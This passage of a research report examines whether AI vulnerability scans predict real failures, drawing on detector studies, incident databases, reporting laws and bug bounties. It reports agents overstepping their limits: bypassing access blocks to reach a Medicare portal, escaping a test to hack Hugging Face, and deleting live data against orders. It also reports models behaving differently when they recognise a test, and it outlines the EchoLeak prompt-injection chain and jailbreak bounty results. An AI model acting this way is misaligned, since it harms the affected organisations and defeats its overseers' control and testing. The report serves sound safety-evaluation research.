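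Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's private reasoning, and that reasoning helps a detector tell a deliberate falsehood from a mistake. Hiding it from the detector raised the average error for misleading and similar behaviours only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in a ranking from Petri, an automated auditing tool that generates its own scenarios, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Two very different tests can therefore agree, but Sheahan and Carroll could not check whether either predicts behaviour in use because they had no production data from the other companies. They suggest that both tests may be measuring general quality more than any specific danger.

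### When models recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it behaves better during tests, its pass rate will overstate how well it behaves in deployment, and running more tests of the same kind will not correct the error.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are by giving GPT-5.2 complete records of its own work and asking whether each came from real use or a test. It labelled 99% to 100% of records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. The obvious clues were exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

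The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for unprompted statements that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it does what its developers intend. They found such statements in 27% of runs on tests for scheming, 1.2% of runs on tests for cheating and 0.018% of real conversations. They found none on tests of ability, such as mathematics problems, although the model could identify almost all of those as tests when asked.

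There is some evidence that models' awareness of being tested changes their results. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced behavioral tests. It can also grow during training. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker found that the rate of awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of a model from one training run.

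Replaying real tasks reduces models' awareness of being tested but does not always remove it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original work, which came from a mix of models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This gap remained when OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed awareness, so the awareness they expressed does not explain it.

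Apollo Research, a safety organisation that tested Astra for deception, was more cautious about its own results. According to the same card, Astra showed awareness in 41% to 51% of Apollo's test runs, depending on how long it reasoned. Partly because of this awareness, and partly because it had only three days to test, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

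Evaluation awareness probably does not explain why the Challenging Prompts performed poorly, because they come from real conversations. It could matter more for scanners, whose probes often look artificial, but none of these experiments included a scanner. A model that recognises "Do Anything Now" as a jailbreak and refuses is behaving correctly, and it would presumably also refuse a real attacker who sent that text. The pass rate is misleading only if the model reacts to something that a real attack would lack, such as a placeholder company name or a tool that returns implausible data.

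### From misbehaviour to incidents

The study counts misbehaviour, much of which would never become an incident. For example, one of the 20 behaviours is asking the user for needless confirmation instead of finishing a task. Even a reply that breaks the rules on violent crime may go to someone who never acts on it. The researchers did not track what happened after the replies.

The study did not measure attacks either. The sample may include conversations in which ChatGPT users tried to get around its rules, but the researchers did not count these attempts or report how many succeeded. Prompt injection is not among the 20 behaviours. The study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' applications that run on OpenAI's models. Many buyers of scanners want to test such applications.

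Using the same detector before and after release makes the two rates comparable, but it can also make a forecast look more accurate than it is. If the detector wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, it adds 10 per 100,000 to both the forecast and the production rate, which is as much as the entire measured rate for some categories. The two figures would then agree partly because they include the same false positives. Checking the forecast against an incident record compiled independently of the detector would be a harder test.

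OpenAI ran the study on its own models, using its own detectors and data that outsiders cannot inspect, but the researchers published their failed prediction and two corrections that weakened their case. No other developer appears to have published a comparable check, although a search of research papers could miss one in a company's own documents.

The study tested no commercial or open-source vulnerability scanners, so the result of 7 out of 13 does not apply to garak or its competitors. The Challenging Prompts came from the same product whose failures they were supposed to predict, an advantage most scanner probes lack. But scanners mainly look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit, so a fair test of them would require a count of successful attacks, which the study does not provide.

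## What incident records show about the failures that scans cover

OpenAI could check its forecasts against its own conversations, but outsiders who want to compare pass rates with failures in deployment have to use public records of AI incidents and vulnerabilities. These records are a good source on how AI systems fail, but they can't show which systems fail most often because they leave out how much people use each one. They also rarely include scan results.

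### What the records contain

The best-known record is the AI Incident Database (AIID), which covers cases where an AI system was involved in alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment. Volunteers submit material, mostly news articles, and human editors review it. The OECD runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which collects news automatically and uses LLMs to classify it. The monitor distinguishes incidents, in which AI led to harm, from hazards, in which AI could plausibly lead to harm.

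*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 AIID held 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. The two probably draw on many of the same news stories, so differences in how they collect and count incidents likely explain much of the gap.

Other records focus on security. ATLAS, a collection published by the US nonprofit research organisation MITRE, contains case studies of both real attacks on AI systems and exercises by researchers. MITRE also runs a scheme for sharing incident reports, but the reports are anonymised, so outsiders can't match them to a product's scan results. CVE, the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, includes flaws in AI products whether or not anyone has exploited them.

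| Record | Who supplies entries | What counts | Scan result or system version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Volunteers, mostly from news | Alleged harm or near-harm | Not routinely |
| OECD monitor | Software that collects news | Harm, or a plausible risk of it | Not routinely |
| MITRE ATLAS | Researchers and security teams | Real attacks and exercises | Product usually named, scan results rare |
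| AVID | Researchers and scanning tools | Weaknesses in AI systems | Scan results possible, with the model's name |
| CVE | Vendors and researchers | A specific flaw in a product | Affected versions, though often vague for online services |

AVID lists weaknesses, including some that garak found, while AIID describes harms, so a scan result and a harm seldom appear in the same record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that such databases mostly hold high-level information that someone has published or volunteered. A researcher can learn from them roughly what happened, but usually not which model version was running or how it had scored before release.

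### How incidents go missing

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that an incident has to pass through to reach a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, record the event and report it. The people who run the database then have to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope.

Losses at these stages compound. In a hypothetical case where an obscure chatbot's incidents had a 50% chance of passing each stage and a famous chatbot's had an 80% chance, fewer than 2% of the obscure chatbot's incidents would reach the database, compared with 26% of the famous one's. The famous chatbot would then appear about 17 times as often, even if both had caused the same number of harms. Mengesha and colleagues expect a similar pattern, with dramatic harms to English-speaking consumers the most likely to be recorded and slow harms to people in remote or marginalised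 groups the least likely.

Even a serious incident at a leading company can stay hidden for months. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) compiles the timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation activity, and notified the government on 10 September. The prime minister made the incident public later that month, so a count of public incidents in August would have missed it.

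Press coverage also determines what the databases contain. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) warns that AIID reflects reporting behaviour more than how often harms occur, because the media prefer surprising or controversial stories. The number of articles about an incident is also a poor guide to its importance. One prolific contributor said they stopped looking for more articles when new ones added nothing or when they ran out of time.

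These biases change over time. Journalists report more incidents when AI gets more attention, but each failure may get less coverage as AI becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that the two effects partly cancel out but that under-reporting probably dominates. If recorded incidents fall after a product's pass rate improves, the decline could therefore be due entirely to reduced press coverage.

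Databases can also overcount incidents. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem. The monitor processes news in four-day windows, so a later article about the same event can become a new entry.

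A similar search of AIID found 12 entries from 2025. Six described individual cases, three were broad accounts of the problem, and three reported safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to respond badly. A researcher validating a scanner against these entries would first have to read them and remove the three test reports. Otherwise, test results would count as the outcome that the scanner is supposed to predict.

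### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

The number of incidents in a database depends on three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms recorded.

Suppose chatbot A handles 10 million conversations a month and causes one harm per million, while chatbot B handles 100,000 and causes 20 per million. A causes ten harms a month and B causes two. If an incident database records 20% of A's harms and 5% of B's because A is more famous, it will gain two entries a month for A and about one a year for B. A would have 20 times as many entries as B, although B causes 20 times as many harms per conversation.

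Large companies appear most often in the records. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) linked 1,901 incidents to the companies involved, and OpenAI had more than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. An older count in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that Tesla and Facebook had the most incidents in AIID, with 6% each. These companies' products also have enormous numbers of users, so the counts don't show that their systems are unusually dangerous.

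If the most popular models also have the strongest defences, as seems plausible, high pass rates will go with high incident counts. A researcher who ignored how widely each model is used could then wrongly conclude that passing scans makes systems more dangerous.

Accounting for how much a system is used can reverse a trend as well as a ranking. Mengesha and colleagues report that crashes involving self-driving vehicles in the US rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But they estimate that the distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so crashes fell from about nine per million miles to between five and six. They could calculate this because US regulators require companies to report crashes and the industry publishes its mileage. Most AI products have no similar reporting requirement or published measure of use.

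For chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues had to piece together a rough estimate. They estimate that people in the US sought support about suicide or self-harm in 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025, and that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million and 4 million of these. The count of bad responses therefore rose by two-thirds, while the rate fell from about 60% to 33%. The true rates may be much lower, because the researchers took OpenAI's results on especially challenging conversations and applied them to all conversations about suicide or self-harm, including those with other companies' chatbots. Their model gave only a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation had fallen.

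Attacks are even harder to turn into a rate, because attackers don't announce themselves and victims rarely report failed attempts. Mengesha and colleagues found that, in data collected by the telecoms company Verizon, confirmed breaches made up 87% of recorded security incidents at large financial firms in one year and 96% in the next. Firms probably deal with failed attacks internally, so outsiders mostly hear about the successful ones. With so few failed attacks on record, researchers cannot calculate a real-world attack success rate to compare with a scan's.

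### Eight cases compared with stock probes

Individual cases can still show whether scanners test for the kinds of failure that occur. The table compares eight prominent cases from 2025 and 2026 with garak's stock probes (those in its public releases before each case). "Yes" means a probe was designed to provoke the same kind of output and had a detector that could flag it. "Partly" means a probe tested one step in the failure, and "no" means no known probe tested any step.

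| Case | What happened | What failed | Stock probe beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data | Model, input filter, handling of links and images | Partly: hidden instructions and leaks through image links |
| Grok, July 2025 | xAI's chatbot posted antisemitic messages after a change to its instructions | Model, instructions, release process | Yes: hateful or toxic output |
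| Replit, July 2025 | A coding agent deleted a company's live database despite orders to change nothing | Model, permissions | No |
| Deloitte, August 2025 | A report for the Australian government cited works that do not exist | Model, human checking | No |
| Chatbots and self-harm, 2025 | Lawsuits alleged that chatbots lacked adequate safeguards for suicidal users | Model, safeguards in long conversations | Partly: single questions on harmful subjects |
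| Claude Code, disclosed November 2025 | A state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent to attack companies and government agencies | Model, controls on misuse | Partly: role-play jailbreaks and requests for malware |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | An agent lost an instruction to ask before acting and deleted its user's emails | Agent's memory, permissions | No |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | An OpenAI agent got past access blocks and reached non-public files | Model, containment, flaw in the portal | No |

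Of the eight cases, one is a "yes", three are "partly" and four are "no". These counts are an illustration, not an estimate of how many incidents scanners cover. The cases are well known, not a random sample, and the coding relies on public descriptions without any new scans. The coding also depends on the choice of scanner. For example, Promptfoo checks for made-up information, so including it would change the Deloitte case to at least "partly".

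The sample is also biased against scanners. If a developer finds a failure with a scan and fixes it before release, there is no incident to record, so incident lists over-represent the failures that testing missed.

Even where the answer is "yes", a scan might not have prevented the incident. Garak had probes for toxic output long before July 2025, but somebody would have had to run them on Grok after its instructions changed, with a detector that recognised the messages.

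EchoLeak shows why testing the parts of an attack separately may not be enough. The attacker sends an email containing instructions disguised as ordinary text to get past Microsoft's filter. When the user later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with private documents. The hidden instructions make Copilot put private data into the address of an image, and the user's software sends that data to the attacker when it tries to load the image. A scan of the model alone would not test the filter, the retrieval or the image loading. EchoLeak has a CVE entry, but Microsoft said that no customers had been affected, so strictly speaking it was a vulnerability and not an incident.

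In the Replit case, a scan might at best have shown that the model sometimes ignores instructions. The agent could do so much damage because it had permission to delete live data. Removing that permission would have prevented the deletion no matter how the model behaved.

Nobody attacked the agent in the Medicare case. According to AIID, it was researching public spending on medicines when it bypassed repeated access blocks. OpenAI later told the government that the model had found a way to make the portal's server run instructions without a password. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) describes the system as a research model and reports that OpenAI found no evidence of access to individual patient records. A scan of OpenAI's public products would not have tested that system. It is debatable whether the breach counts as a failure in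 deployment, but it affected an organisation outside OpenAI.

### Searching a list well and having the right list

No published study appears to have matched a large sample of AI incidents to the probes in a scanner. The closest work compares tests with categories of risk. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 benchmarks and found that most of its risk categories had at least one benchmark mainly devoted to them. But none of the benchmarks tested whether an agent forgets a safety instruction when software condenses a long conversation to save space, as happened in the OpenClaw case. None tested how failures spread between agents in real deployments either, although nine focused on multi-agent safety.

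Counting categories can therefore make coverage look better than it is. A benchmark can include "multi-agent safety" and still miss how groups of agents fail in practice. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that benchmark developers list the risks they leave out and adjust their results for how common each problem is in real use. Listing the omitted risks is easy, but adjusting the results is much harder because incident databases do not show how common any problem is.

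Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, distinguishes between searching thoroughly for failures within a fixed list of threats, which automated tools often do better than people, and noticing that the list is incomplete.

Gaikwad compares this with the history of cryptography. For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged systems mainly by the strength of their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed cash machine fraud and found that almost all of it came from programming errors, deployment mistakes and criminals exploiting human procedures, rather than from breaking the mathematics. In the Replit and Deloitte cases, permissions and human checking similarly mattered as much as the model.

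Gaikwad also ran a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, using 75 harmful requests from the public HarmBench suite. The model gave no unsafe answers in English, which by the rule of three puts an upper bound of about 4% on its English failure rate. When Gaikwad machine-translated the requests into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, the model answered 35 of the 375 prompts (9.3%) unsafely. The rate in each of these languages was above that bound, from 6.7% to 10.7%.

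The exact rates are uncertain because a small model labelled the answers and no native speakers checked the labels or the translations. Gaikwad reports a p-value of 0.0013 for the difference between English and the other languages, but the test treats the 375 translated prompts as independent, when they are five translations of each of the same 75 requests. The evidence is probably somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

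Companies can learn about missing threats from incidents and add them to their tests. Gaikwad accepts that this helps but points out that incident databases rely mostly on English-language news. A scanner with English probes and a database of English news could both miss the same harm to Yoruba speakers. Researchers who used that database to validate the scanner would then find no incidents where the scanner found no failures, and count this as a success for the scanner.

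### Reporting duties in the EU and California

Mandatory reporting could fill some of these gaps, because companies would have to disclose failures that journalists never hear about. By December 2026, the EU and California both had reporting laws, but neither had produced public data suitable for testing a scanner.

The EU's AI Act contains two separate duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", to report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. That duty is in force. Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as some used in hiring, to report to national authorities.

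Article 73 has little practical effect so far. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that define high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. It did not postpone Article 73 itself, but the article's reporting duty covers almost nothing until those rules apply. Preparations are also incomplete. Forkast reports that only nine of the 27 member states had fully designated their supervisory authorities by June 2026, and Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists the Commission's guidance on reporting as a draft.

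*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* describes a draft of the EU code of practice for general-purpose models that asked companies to report the chain of events, the root cause and, where possible, the outputs that led to the incident. With that information, a researcher could judge much more reliably whether a stock probe tested for the failure. But Mengesha and colleagues point out that EU reports go to different authorities, and that nobody has to combine or publish them.

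Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that, under the 2026 changes, the AI Office will collect the serious incident reports for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI within very large online platforms. The Office can also order these companies to keep documents and explain their systems, so it could ask for scan results and usage figures and compare them with incidents. The law doesn't require it to do so, and it may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act.

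California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). The threshold is high. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), reportable events include catastrophic harm and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. A report must give the date and nature of the incident, but the firm's summary mentions no requirement to give test results or usage figures.

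California's *SB 53* exempts the reports from the state's public records law. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary, but it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information (McGuireWoods, 2025), so nobody outside government will be able to match an incident in the summary to a model's pass rate.

SB 53's first major test came in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked the state to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The Medicare breach would probably have fallen below the threshold too, since it caused no known injury.

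*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, urges California to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. More states are adopting similar laws. New York's takes effect in 2027, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as having enacted one too. But a law limited to a few developers and to catastrophes should produce very few reports. If nearly every model has no reported incidents, the reports cannot show whether models with higher pass rates are safer. Testing whether a scanner's pass rates predict incidents would require records of smaller and more frequent failures, along with each system's version and how much people used it.

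## What bug bounties find after internal testing

Bug bounties record the smaller, more frequent failures that are missing from incident databases. A company lists the systems and kinds of flaw it will pay for, and outsiders report what they find. The company's staff, or a platform such as HackerOne, check that each report is genuine, within the rules and not a duplicate, then set a reward based on the flaw's severity. The systems have usually passed the company's internal tests, so a valid report often reveals a failure that those tests missed.

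If pass rates predict failures, bounty hunters should find fewer valid bugs, for the same effort, in systems with higher pass rates. No company appears to have published the data needed to check this for an AI vulnerability scanner. The nearest evidence comes from ordinary software and from a few AI bounty programmes that have published results.

### Flaws that earlier software tests missed

In 2016 the US Department of Defense invited hackers to attack some of its public websites, in a programme called Hack the Pentagon. Alex Romero, who was responsible for the sites' security, recalls in Decipher's *'Drive It Like You Stole It'* that he had already tried every available hacking tool. His team had also commissioned penetration tests, in which experts try to break in, to avoid being embarrassed by what the hackers found.

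The 1,410 participants in a Department of Defense bug bounty submitted 1,189 reports, of which 138 described valid and unique flaws. Earlier penetration tests had missed all 138, according to the U.S. Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*. The first report arrived 13 minutes after the bounty opened, according to a Department of Defense document. The programme cost $150,000, about half of it in rewards, and the department estimated that a comparable audit would have cost more than $1 million.

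The 138 flaws do not show that the earlier tests were poor, because the U.S. Digital Service does not say how many flaws those tests found. The Department of Defense had presumably fixed those flaws, so hackers could not find them again. The tests would have caught 88% of all known flaws if they had found 1,000, but only 10% if they had found 15. The department later acknowledged that the sites were static and not important to operations, so the results may not apply to more complex systems.

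*Uprising in the Valley* (Fisher, 2021) records the recollections of Alex Rice, who worked on security at Facebook before co-founding HackerOne. Facebook had paid for 52 penetration tests in a year, which found about 80 flaws. The team was finding fewer and fewer, so it felt confident when it launched a bug bounty on a Friday in 2011. By Monday morning, it had about 300 confirmed flaws. If all 300 existed during the penetration tests, those tests had found only about 21% of the 380 flaws then known.

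Rice recalled these figures a decade later, after founding a company that sells bug bounty services. Some of the 300 flaws may have been new, since a website's code keeps changing. But even if half were new, a year of weekly tests would have missed about 150.

Outsiders also tend to find different flaws than internal teams do. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, examined 25,358 valid reports for Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome browser, and 6,066 for Firefox. In both browsers, internal and external reports differed significantly in the type of weakness, its severity and the part of the program affected. About 79% of external Chromium reports concerned versions the public was using, compared with 50% of internal reports.

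### Anthropic's private bounty and public challenge

Anthropic tested its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that check what users send to a model and what the model writes back, with a private bounty and a public challenge. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the private bounty. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The top reward was $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which here meant a single method that worked on all ten questions. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards.

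Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports, but none contained a universal jailbreak. Nine reports succeeded on more than six questions. Anthropic still paid $95,000 in total because rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

One report appeared to show success on all ten questions, but Anthropic traced the result to an error in the software around the classifier, which briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this error.

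The number of failures the bounty found depends on the definition of failure. Participants found no universal jailbreaks, but in more than 30 reports they got an acceptable answer to the easiest question. The software developer Simon Willison criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. But Sharma and colleagues think many high-scoring answers exploited the grading system and were much less useful than their scores suggest.

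The private bounty tested a prototype that was too strict for ordinary use, refusing about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Anthropic then built a version that refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the same model without classifiers. In an automated test, this version blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the unprotected model. No single kind of attack in the test got answers to all ten target questions. Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers also protected against universal jailbreaks.

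The Decoder reported that Anthropic ran a public demo from 3 to 10 February 2025. A third-party summary of the results, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, reports that the system withstood attacks for five days. Four participants then got past all eight levels, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a true universal jailbreak.

| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
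| Version of the classifiers | Strict prototype | Less strict later version |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% of all traffic | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Active participants | About 183 | 339 |
| Questions to answer | 10 | 8 |
| People who answered all of them | 0 | 4 |

The weaker result in public could be due to the less strict classifiers, the larger number of attackers or the smaller number of questions. Nobody can separate these causes, because all three changed at once.

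The automated test and the public challenge are a rare example of a fixed test followed by a bounty. The demo may not have matched the tested version exactly, but a block rate above 95% did not rule out a universal jailbreak. An average over thousands of attempts can be high even if one method works on every question. The classifiers did make attacks much harder, since only four of the 339 participants got through.

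### Bounties at OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI has run several bounties for universal jailbreaks on biological questions. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer ten biological and chemical safety questions. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) reduced the number of questions to five and offered $25,000 for the first complete success. *Bio Bug Bounty* says OpenAI has since made this a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. These announcements give the rules and rewards but no results, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone succeeded.

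In March 2026, OpenAI also launched a broader bounty for safety problems, which takes reports through Bugcrowd. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes jailbreaks that only produce rude language or information that is easy to find online, though a scanner could count either as a successful attack.

Google paid $890,000 for AI flaws in 2025, out of about $17 million for all products, according to heise online's *Google*. At an event in Tokyo, it paid $400,000 for 70 valid reports about AI, or about $5,700 per report. Google started a dedicated AI programme in October 2025. Heise online puts the programme's payments for the year at $390,000, while TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000.

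These are Google's own figures, and a payout total is weak evidence of how safe a product is. Google could pay more because its AI has more flaws, because it raised its rewards, or because more people looked. Readers can't compare Google's 70 reports with Anthropic's 113 without knowing how many hours hunters spent, and the two companies also paid for different things.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) surveyed 264 AI vendors and found that Microsoft had changed its AI bounty rules more often than any other. Most of those changes concerned rewards. Microsoft also publishes a separate severity scale for AI flaws. The survey lists Microsoft and Mozilla among nine companies that actively support reports of AI flaws.

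### What the rules leave out

Most AI vendors do not run a bounty. Piao and colleagues found that 40% of vendors paid for reports of flaws, 16% accepted reports without paying, and 36% gave outsiders no way to report flaws. Ten vendors ran private programmes whose rules outsiders could not see. Only 18% mentioned AI flaws in their policies.

The table shows how often policies that mentioned each kind of AI flaw accepted or excluded it.

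| Kind of flaw | Policies accepting it | Policies excluding it |
|---|---|---|
| Access to other people's data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up information | 1 | 6 |

Google excluded jailbreaks from its bug bounty, arguing that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. OpenAI excluded problems with a model's behaviour, arguing that they are not separate flaws it can fix directly. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's dedicated AI programme still excludes jailbreaks, along with alignment issues.

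Jailbreaks and harmful output are also among the main things garak and similar scanners test for. A company could therefore have a poor pass rate on jailbreak probes and no bounty reports about jailbreaks because it doesn't pay for them. Bounty reports can also reveal access control flaws that a prompt-based scanner missed, since bounties usually cover access controls and these scanners mostly don't test them.

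Bounty rules also match recorded harms poorly. Piao and colleagues linked about 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to companies in their survey. They classed 41% of the incidents as content problems, such as discrimination, toxicity and misinformation, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such problems. The database's reliance on news stories may inflate the 41%. Even so, for many kinds of failure, a company's bounty records would contain nothing to compare with its scan results.

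### Comparing the two lists of flaws

A company that runs both a scanner and a bug bounty on the same version of a system can compare the results to estimate the scanner's recall, the share of all real flaws it finds. Suppose the scanner finds 40 flaws, the bounty finds 25, and five appear on both lists. The scanner found five of the bounty's 25 flaws, so its estimated recall is 20%.

The overlap also gives an estimate of the total number of flaws, through a method called capture-recapture. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace it to 1896, when the biologist C. G. J. Petersen used it to estimate how many fish were migrating into a Danish fjord. A biologist tags a first catch of fish, releases them, and later checks what share of a second catch has tags. If the share is small, the population must be much larger than the first catch.

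Here the scanner's findings are the tagged fish and the bounty is the second catch. If the bounty's findings resemble a random sample of all N flaws, the scanner should have found the same share of both:

40 / N = 5 / 25, so N = 40 × 25 / 5 = 200.

The scan and the bounty together found 60 different flaws, so about 140 would remain undiscovered.

An overlap of five is too small for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the scanner's share runs from about 7% to 41%, which puts the total anywhere from about 100 to almost 600. A standard correction for small samples, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) also uses, adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result:

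N = (41 × 26) / 6 − 1 ≈ 177.

The entries on the lists also have to be the same kind of thing. A scanner may report hundreds of failed answers that all come from one flaw, while a bounty hunter describes that flaw once. Somebody has to group the failed answers by flaw and decide which flaws match the bounty reports. If that person misses one of the five matches, the estimate rises from 200 to 250.

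### Why the estimate can be far too low or too high

Capture-recapture assumes that whether the scanner finds a flaw doesn't affect the chance that bounty hunters will find it too. In practice, some flaws are easy to find by any method. *Analysis of a capture-recapture estimator for the size of populations* (2011) explains that the estimate is too low when the same members of a population are easy to catch both times.

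The example below is an invented system with 200 flaws, 20 of them easy to find. The scan and the bounty each find 80% of the easy flaws but few of the hard ones. The overlaps are averages, so they may not be whole numbers.

| | Real flaws | Scanner finds | Bounty finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 16 | 16 | 12.8 |
| Hard | 180 | 24 | 9 | 1.2 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 25 | 14 |

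The estimate is 40 × 25 / 14, or about 71 flaws, just over a third of the real number. The scanner also appears to have caught 56% of the bounty's findings, although it found only 20% of all the flaws. A company that relied on either figure would think its system was safer than it is.

Bounty rules can push the estimate in the other direction. Suppose 30 of the 40 flaws the scanner found in the first example were jailbreaks, which the bounty did not pay for. Only the other ten could have appeared on both lists, so the estimate becomes 10 × 25 / 5 = 50 flaws of the kinds the bounty covers, instead of 200 flaws of all kinds. The scanner's estimated recall is still 20%, but only for the kinds the bounty covers.

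The overlap can disappear if the company fixes everything the scanner finds before the bounty starts, as is sensible for a live product. Bounty rules that exclude known problems can also reduce it. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* offer no reward for issues that Google already knows about, and OpenAI's safety bounty excludes easily found and widely known issues, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. A company that wants to measure overlap could run the bounty on an unfixed copy of the product with no real user data, and count duplicate reports even if it does not pay for them.

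*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) notes that researchers have judged how complete an LLM security audit is by using capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between separate searches. Every such estimate, it says, needs an assumption that the data cannot test. It also cites a study that applied the method to LLM judges counting label errors and produced intervals that were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count. The share of bounty findings that the scanner caught is therefore worth reporting with its interval, but the estimated total number of vulnerabilities is only a rough guide.

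### From valid reports to incidents

Most vulnerabilities reported to these programmes never led to a known attack. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 37 exploited flaws among the 25,358 valid reports for Chromium (about one in 700) and 18 among the 6,066 for Firefox (about one in 340). Attackers may have exploited others undetected, and some flaws did no harm because someone reported them first.

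The exploited flaws also differed from the typical external report. All 37 in Chromium affected versions in public use, and 71% were high severity, compared with 45% of external reports. These percentages are uncertain because so few flaws were exploited, but they suggest a scanner could match a bounty's findings well and still miss many of the flaws attackers use.

The number of valid reports can also change even if the system stays the same. In July 2026 the newsletter tl;dr sec summarised bounty hunter Luke Stephens's view that AI lets anyone who subscribes to a leading model find serious flaws. The supply of reports has therefore risen and payouts have fallen. If a company's pass rate improved over the same period while its bounty reports doubled, the scanner might not be at fault, because the hunters might have better tools.

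Bounties would be easier to compare if the number of valid reports were divided by the effort behind them. Anthropic estimated the hours spent on its private bounty from usage logs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later Anthropic programme that counted attack queries only from users whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to exclude people who were not really attacking. A bounty that keeps only submitted reports has no record of people who searched and found nothing.

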